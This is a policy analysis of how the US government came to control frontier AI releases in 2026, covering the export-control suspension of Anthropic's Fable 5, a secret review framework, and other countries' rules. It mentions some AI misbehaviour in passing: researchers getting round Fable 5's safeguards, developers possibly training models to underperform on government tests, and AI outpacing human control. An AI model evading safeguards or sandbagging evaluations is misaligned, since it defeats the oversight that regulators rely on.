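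This is the best evidence for the officials' claim that existing law gives them power over AI companies. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can show deception by comparing what a company told customers with what it knew. Proving an unfair practice would be harder. The agency would have to show that the practice substantially injured consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. A hacked company might not count as a consumer, and an attack that the developer stopped in time might have injured nobody.

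The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5. It can seek an order setting conditions and then fine the company for breaking them. In 2012 it put Facebook under a 20-year privacy order with regular outside assessments, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A similar order could require OpenAI to get outside safety audits without a new law, but it would apply only to OpenAI and would come only after something had gone wrong.

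## Has the administration deregulated frontier AI in practice?

On paper, Trump has deregulated frontier AI. He cancelled Biden's reporting requirement and put nothing binding in its place. But officials have sometimes intervened before anything went wrong. In June 2026 they made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own, although no law required either company to get permission before a release. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy", in which officials shape the industry case by case without spelling out the rules.

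### Testing agreements and a blacklisting

The mildest part of this policy, testing agreements with AI developers, predates Trump's return to office. CAISI, which the administration recently renamed CAISSI, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar ones in May 2026, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). CAISI gets access to unreleased models to evaluate their abilities and national security risks, but it has no power to stop a release.

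CAISI has also become less open. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, says CAISI hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees will soften or withhold the findings, while others hope that being closer to Trump will bring CAISI more money.

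The Pentagon took a harsher step in March 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries, according to an article for the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. The designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued to overturn it. The dispute was about the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. In June Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly restrict lawful government use. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept its access to Mythos under a waiver.

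A government can choose its suppliers without regulating anybody, but a label that also stops other companies from using a product in their defence work is closer to a penalty. In March officials punished Anthropic for restricting its models too much. A different department acted in June because it thought Anthropic had not restricted them enough.

### The order Trump would not sign

Officials started planning a formal review of new models after Anthropic briefed them on Mythos in April. One senior official called the model a "red flashing light", Hindustan Times reported, and Bessent worried about attacks on banks. The resulting draft order invited companies to give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before public release. The companies wanted 14 days, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Tom's Hardware mentions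 reports of an earlier draft that would have made the review compulsory.

Trump called off the signing on 21 May and told reporters he didn't "want to do anything to get in the way" of America's lead over China. Sacks had warned in a last-minute call that the order would slow innovation, which surprised White House staff who thought he supported it. Musk and Zuckerberg had also objected.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted more regulation. Lau and Frame describe a letter, organised by a group called Humans First, in which 62 conservative activists, faith leaders and academics asked for compulsory testing and government approval before release. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said "it would be insane" not to give the intelligence agencies early access.

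### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a shorter version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

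Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump set no limit on how long the partners might have the model before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner either, and that a model might in theory never reach the public.

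Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so companies don't need permission under the order. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export-control law, and it did so ten days later.

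Altman said the order "gets the balance right", while Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary review would leave gaps if a major developer refused to take part or if 30 days were too short to find the dangers.

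### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

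The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a grave weakness, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after begging Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

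Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Applying this standard to everyone, it wrote, would nearly halt new releases. More than a hundred security leaders also thought that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. Their support makes Anthropic's account more credible, although the company had an interest in playing the problem down. The government may have had stronger evidence, but it published none. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have raised a false alarm.

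### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular export from then on. The department doesn't have to publish a draft or ask for comments. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported.

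Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in this. First, the rule Lutnick cited is about military intelligence users from a list of countries, while his letter covered nearly all foreigners, including a Canadian programmer with no military ties. Second, and more basically, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country under the export rules only if someone "releases" the technology, and people who use Fable 5 see its answers but never its weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

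The government's best reply is that a foreign company could use enough of the answers to train its own model, a process called distillation. But engineers can similarly work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the government's authority plausible, especially over weights and over answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon, but he is less sure that it extends to all use of a model. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law doesn't already cover it.

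Officials would have had a clearer legal basis for the Fable restrictions if they had kept a Biden rule that put the weights of advanced models on the list of controlled technology. The Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025 in the name of deregulation. Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued over the restrictions on 23 June. Lutnick lifted them a week later, which left the legal question unsettled.

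### The terms of release

At first, White House officials wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

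The administration lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. It had trained a new filter to block the technique Amazon found, and conceded that the filter would also block harmless requests more often. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

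Some of these are sensible commitments that a safety law might well require. But Anthropic made them in private while its main product was off the market, and no other company had to make the same ones.

Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to explain the legal basis for the controls. Trahan complained that appointees were deciding who got access to new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, the security leaders objected that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Foreign defenders fared worst, because the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute,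 argued that all software has flaws that need patching and that finding one is not a national emergency.

### OpenAI waits for a green light

On the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch. Altman wrote that the change was "bad news" and that the government had requested it. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

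In this case, officials apparently sent no letter and issued no legal order. OpenAI agreed to a request from officials who had shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier. It might have agreed anyway, since it already had a testing agreement and wanted good relations with the government, but refusing would have looked risky. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the episode as evidence that the government was not just singling out Anthropic.

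The delays, 19 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6, were short compared with an average lead over China of seven months, and much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would require before a company used a new model in research. But they still held up finished American models, which is what officials say safety laws would do. None of the three state frontier laws would have delayed either model.

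### A seven-page secret

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time, at the end of July, and presented it on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not publish it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the administration would not share things with everyone just because they were unclassified.

Most public details come from people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or the risks. It excludes open-weight models. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials, rather than a single office, would run the review.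 They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Officials withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August remark. They also cited the exemption for internal deliberations, although they had already discussed the framework with the companies.

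The government has good reasons to keep parts of the testing secret. A foreign government could learn from the test questions which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer could train its model to do badly on those questions. These reasons don't explain why a company isn't allowed to read how to apply, how long a decision takes or who makes it.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Analysts with different politics have called the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, described the June order as a "de facto involuntary" regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials set a standard, choose who gets a model early and tell the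 company when it may release the model to everyone else. Conner argues that no single step creates a licence, but that a company that has watched the government shut down Fable 5 will treat a request as an order.

Ordinary licensing has some features that make it bearable for the applicant. The FDA, which Sacks uses as his warning, is a useful comparison.

| Feature | New drug at the FDA | Export controls on Fable 5 | Voluntary framework |
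|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | None for AI models | No, and the threshold is classified |
| Application | Yes | Possible in law, but Anthropic negotiated instead | A company can ask whether its model is covered |
| Deadline | Target dates for a decision | None for lifting the controls | Up to 30 days of access, but no known deadline for a decision |
| Reasons | Written, and specific to the drug | A general risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | None known |
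| Appeal | A hearing, then the courts | Inside the department, with little court review | None known, and the order creates no enforceable rights |

Lutnick's letter imposed a literal licence requirement on Fable 5, but it applied to foreigners' access after release, not to the release itself. GPT-5.6 comes closer to pre-release approval in practice, because OpenAI held back a finished model until officials were satisfied. On paper, the framework doesn't require approval, since a company may decline to take part. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether any developer has declined or what would happen if one did.

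So the label describes the government's power better than its procedure. Officials can stop a release, as a licensing agency can, but a developer gets almost none of the protections an FDA applicant has. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico this was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. They are interested parties, but under Biden's reporting duty they at least knew what to report, and no model was taken off the market because of it.

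### The administration's account

The administration doesn't accept that it has started regulating AI. Trump wrote in the June order that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and he presented the review as cooperation on cybersecurity. On this account, the export controls were an emergency measure against one company that would not cooperate, and they ended once it cooperated. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said the administration wanted to unleash innovation, support the safe release of advanced models and protect national security.

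This account is partly convincing. Every government keeps emergency powers, and a government that used them once in three weeks has not necessarily built a licensing system. The account fits GPT-5.6 less well, because nobody has accused OpenAI of refusing to cooperate and officials have not described any emergency that its model created.

The policy may also look inconsistent because Trump's advisers disagree. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross often pushed for more scrutiny, while Sacks argued for less, as did Zuckerberg and Huang from outside the government. The Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times reported that Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss possible safeguards. Health officials joined some meetings about biological weapons, and the NSA and the CIA took part in some of the evaluations.

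Their opponents could call the president directly. On the day in September when Trump wrote that AI needed only a strong president, he called in to a live event hosted by Sacks's podcast. Huang took the call on stage, and Trump told the audience that robots would not take over. White House officials complained that they struggled to build agreement when chief executives went straight to Trump, and executives complained that they could not tell where the policy was going.

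The division explains why Trump scrapped one order in May and signed a weaker one in June. It explains the Fable episode less well. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the problem to Bessent, who favours more scrutiny, but Sacks defended the export controls in public. His opposition to an "FDA for AI" evidently didn't stop him from supporting a shutdown with less procedure than the FDA would have to follow. The departures of Wiles and Cairncross have weakened the side that wanted more scrutiny, but the administration still has the power that side helped to build.

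### Discretion or a statute?

Discretion lets the government act quickly. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 came out, while Congress has tried for years to pass a frontier safety law without success. Officials can also respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee, and leave alone the hundreds of models that pose no risk. Start-ups with weak models have no forms to fill in, so they avoid the fixed compliance costs that worry Sacks.

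The unpublished framework is bad for competition in other ways. Companies that attended the August meeting know roughly what the government wants, while challengers that weren't invited have to guess. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Even excluding open-weight models from the framework may hurt the companies that make them. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

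The larger danger is favouritism. If officials can delay one company's model and let a rival's through, every developer has a reason to please them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could demand concessions before letting a company earn any revenue from its model, and that it could eventually demand a say in what the model may say. Conner imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican Party before an election but not to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. But the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court when Commerce acted, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the shutdown. The decision may still have been honest, but Anthropic had no way to check.

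How well discretion serves safety depends on what it covers. The NSA's test measures cyber abilities, not whether a model helps with biological weapons or escapes control. The review comes shortly before release, which is probably too late to prevent an incident during internal testing, such as July's attack on Hugging Face. A company that expects a shutdown when someone reports a flaw also has less reason to invite outsiders to look for flaws. The Atlantic Council article makes a similar point about CAISI, which depends on companies choosing to share information.

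The article proposes a statute that would keep the emergency power but require officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model. They would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours and renew the order with new evidence after 30 days. For Fable 5, the committees would have had the finding by 14 June. The order would have lapsed on 12 July, but Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, so the time limit would have changed nothing. The written finding would have mattered much more, because officials would have had to say what Fable 5 could do that other models could not. The FRONTIER Act sets a higher bar by requiring an imminent catastrophic risk. The Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, would almost certainly not have met that bar.

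If Anthropic was right about the flaw, a statute with a high bar would have spared customers and security teams 19 days without the model, but if Sacks was right, it might have left a dangerous product on sale while lawyers argued. Legislators could reduce that risk by allowing milder steps. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies for the cases in between. An official with such remedies might have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days and left the rest of Fable 5 running.

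## How have other governments weighed competitiveness against safety rules?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has held most of the milder powers that Rasser found the US government lacked. It can demand documents from an AI developer, test a model itself, ask the developer to fix problems, and restrict the model in Europe if that fails. Britain has promised a frontier AI law since 2024 but has not introduced one. Japan and India mostly promote AI, while South Korea imposes binding duties but very small fines. China regulates what chatbots may tell the public more tightly than it regulates catastrophic risk. All six governments want a bigger AI industry, so their choices offer some evidence on whether safety rules and growth conflict as sharply as American officials say.

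### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. The Act has no revenue test, but a developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and attack. These systemic risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

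These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, companies could sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

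The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to developers of the most advanced models, with questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be

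0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion,

or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

If Amazon's report on Fable 5 had led to a European case, officials could have asked Anthropic for a fix first, and Anthropic could have challenged their decision in the EU's courts. But the officials would probably have moved more slowly than Lutnick did. The AI Office took almost four weeks to send its first questions.

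The office may also struggle to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This may be partly because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when the attack happened. California, New York and Illinois at least require large developers to summarise the risks of using models internally.

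### Did competitiveness weaken the EU's rules?

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued for lighter European regulation in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, his September 2024 report for the Commission. He found that about 70% of the most important general-purpose models since 2017 had come from the United States, and counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Large American companies can hire people to deal with all these laws and regulators, but a European start-up may find it easier to move abroad.

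Mario Draghi blamed Europe's weak competitiveness not only on regulation but also on expensive energy, too little investment in risky companies, and a market that national rules still divide. Repealing the AI Act would not make electricity cheaper or help Mistral raise money. The Act may even make the market less divided, since it gives frontier developers one law for 27 countries, much as Trump wants one law for 50 states.

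A year later Draghi called for a pause in the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as health and critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), rules for AI used in jobs, education, credit and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys moved to August 2028.

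The EU did not loosen its duties on frontier AI. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year delay that would also have covered general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the omnibus left those duties on schedule. The omnibus also widened the AI Office's powers over some systems built on general-purpose models, including the power to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue.

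The EU therefore made its largest concession to competitiveness on the high-risk rules, which apply to hospitals, banks and employers, and kept the rules that apply to a handful of developers. That seems sensible, because the cost of the high-risk rules falls on many smaller companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called AI "a transformative technology" but warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", as quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

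European rules can still reduce Europeans' access to products. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though its complaint was mainly about data protection law. The AI Office must also consider how Washington will react to a fine. When the EU announced an €890 million penalty against Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", Soares reported. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early and with confidence, evidently because they feared it might not.

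### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, a pledge quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Ministers planned a short bill requiring those companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. In 2025 they postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. They promised a more comprehensive bill instead, but by March 2026 they had published neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

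Meanwhile, the institute tests models under voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he also said ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

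That access depended on Washington as well as the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting such models, and that the institute resumed its work only in the autumn. A British law making the tests a condition of selling a model in Britain would have given American companies a commercial reason to lobby their government for permission, though it could not have forced the United States to allow the tests.

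It is unclear what Britain gained by waiting. Most of the companies the bill would have covered were American, and the largest already let the institute test their models, so requiring them to by law would probably not have deterred many investors. Ministers may have been more worried about annoying Trump than about the cost of the tests.

In October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Ministers were considering compulsory incident reporting, but Polo feared it might apply only to the organisations attacked. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. It is unlikely to pass without the government's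 support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

### Burnham's proposed compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham took office in July 2026 and at first presented AI mainly as a way to improve public services and the economy. His new AI Taskforce was meant to "unlock growth and prosperity across the country", according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

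By 30 November, Britain's Burnham was telling a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said AI companies had brought AI self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer" by using AI to build their next models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham also said that AI had helped attackers force Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before.

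Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

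The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government's budget also added £500 million for cyber defence, testing frontier AI and protecting public services.

The second and third aims resemble what Illinois already requires by law, but Burnham has only asked the companies to cooperate. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Under the bill as Downing Street describes it, a hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would not have to report anything. The compact would also need support from the United States and China, both G20 members. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

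### China's content rules and industrial support

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities, and in practice it can't open the service to the public until they accept the filing. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should test models on a sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers should be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

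The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering a service to the Chinese public. They also contain nothing like Article 55's duty to assess whether a model could escape human control. The government's AI safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is guidance rather than law.

Officials combine these controls with strong support for the industry. The Interim Measures give development and security equal weight, and the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for AI agents and devices to be in use across more than 70% of the key areas it covers by 2027. The plan also encouraged open-source models, which help Chinese companies win users abroad. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported that Xi said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI. That principle clearly serves the interests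 of a country that is behind.

China's record complicates the American race argument, because America's main rival has required something close to pre-release approval for public chatbots since 2023. The system caused delays. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. Yet Chinese developers went on to build models only months behind the American frontier, and chip shortages explain much of that gap. A company can evidently keep training its next model while its consumer chatbot awaits approval.

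### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, asks companies to try to cooperate with government policy and contains no penalties. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supports technical cooperation on risk but has stressed that countries may supervise models differently, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

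South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under the act, a company whose system took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, and meets the government's other criteria, must assess and reduce the system's risks, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. President Lee Jae Myung told the United Nations that AI could drive "new prosperity" but would deepen inequality if countries did not prepare for it, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

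India's November 2025 AI guidelines include the principle "innovation over restraint" and rely on existing law. India has been stricter about content. In February 2026 it required online platforms to label AI-generated material and gave them much less time to remove unlawful posts.

| Government | Binding duties on frontier developers | Officials on competitiveness | Main change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
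| EU | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Simplify rules, but the most advanced models bring new risks | Enforcement began, while high-risk rules moved to 2027 and 2028 |
| UK | None specific to frontier AI | AI is central to growth, and law is a fallback | Ministers postponed the bill, and Burnham now wants a global compact |
| China | Filing, content and labelling rules for public services | Development and security matter equally | Compulsory labels and the "AI Plus" plan |
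| Japan | A duty to try to cooperate, without penalties | Promotion comes first | Promotion Act in force |
| South Korea | Manage and report risks above 10²⁶ operations | AI can drive prosperity if the country prepares | Basic Act in force, with fines on hold |
| India | None specific to frontier AI | "Innovation over restraint" | Guidelines, and labelling rules for platforms |

These differences explain little about what makes a country competitive. Neither Japan, which has no penalties, nor the EU, which has fines, has produced a frontier model. Money, chips and skilled people probably matter much more. Strict rules are also less of a burden on a country without a frontier developer, because they fall mostly on foreign companies. That makes the EU's choice easier than America's, and it gives US officials some reason to suspect that Europeans are mainly regulating other countries' companies.

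### The September call and the American refusal

Governments have also tried to set common rules. No country is legally bound by any of the statements below.

| Statement | Who backed it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 61 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India |
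| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | United States, China, United Kingdom, Japan, Google, Meta |
| Guterres's appeal, 23 November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General (nobody else was asked to sign) | Not applicable |

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the September call as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain thresholds. The other signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South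 Africa and Kenya.

Asking companies to adopt mandatory testing is a little odd, because only governments can mandate it. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, where the law already requires evaluation. Some of the others have done less. When reporters asked whether Canada was taking a leading role, its AI minister pointed to proposed rules on chatbots and a $150 million investment in safer AI research (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

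InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported that Stubb and Støre deliberately did not ask for a slowdown and hoped that the United States and China would join later. Stubb would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that companies would carry on while governments negotiated. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States should instead enforce the laws they already have.

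Trump rejected the idea the next day in his speech to the General Assembly, dismissing international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the United States would instead monitor the technology through the Justice Department. His officials were negotiating with China about AI incidents that same week, so he was refusing supervision by an international body rather than every agreement with another country.

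American companies were more willing. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Altman asked for common ways to measure models' abilities and report incidents. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

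### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France, who had not signed the September call, brought governments and companies together to agree on a call of his own. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The other five countries had already backed the September call, so Macron's main achievement was to add companies.

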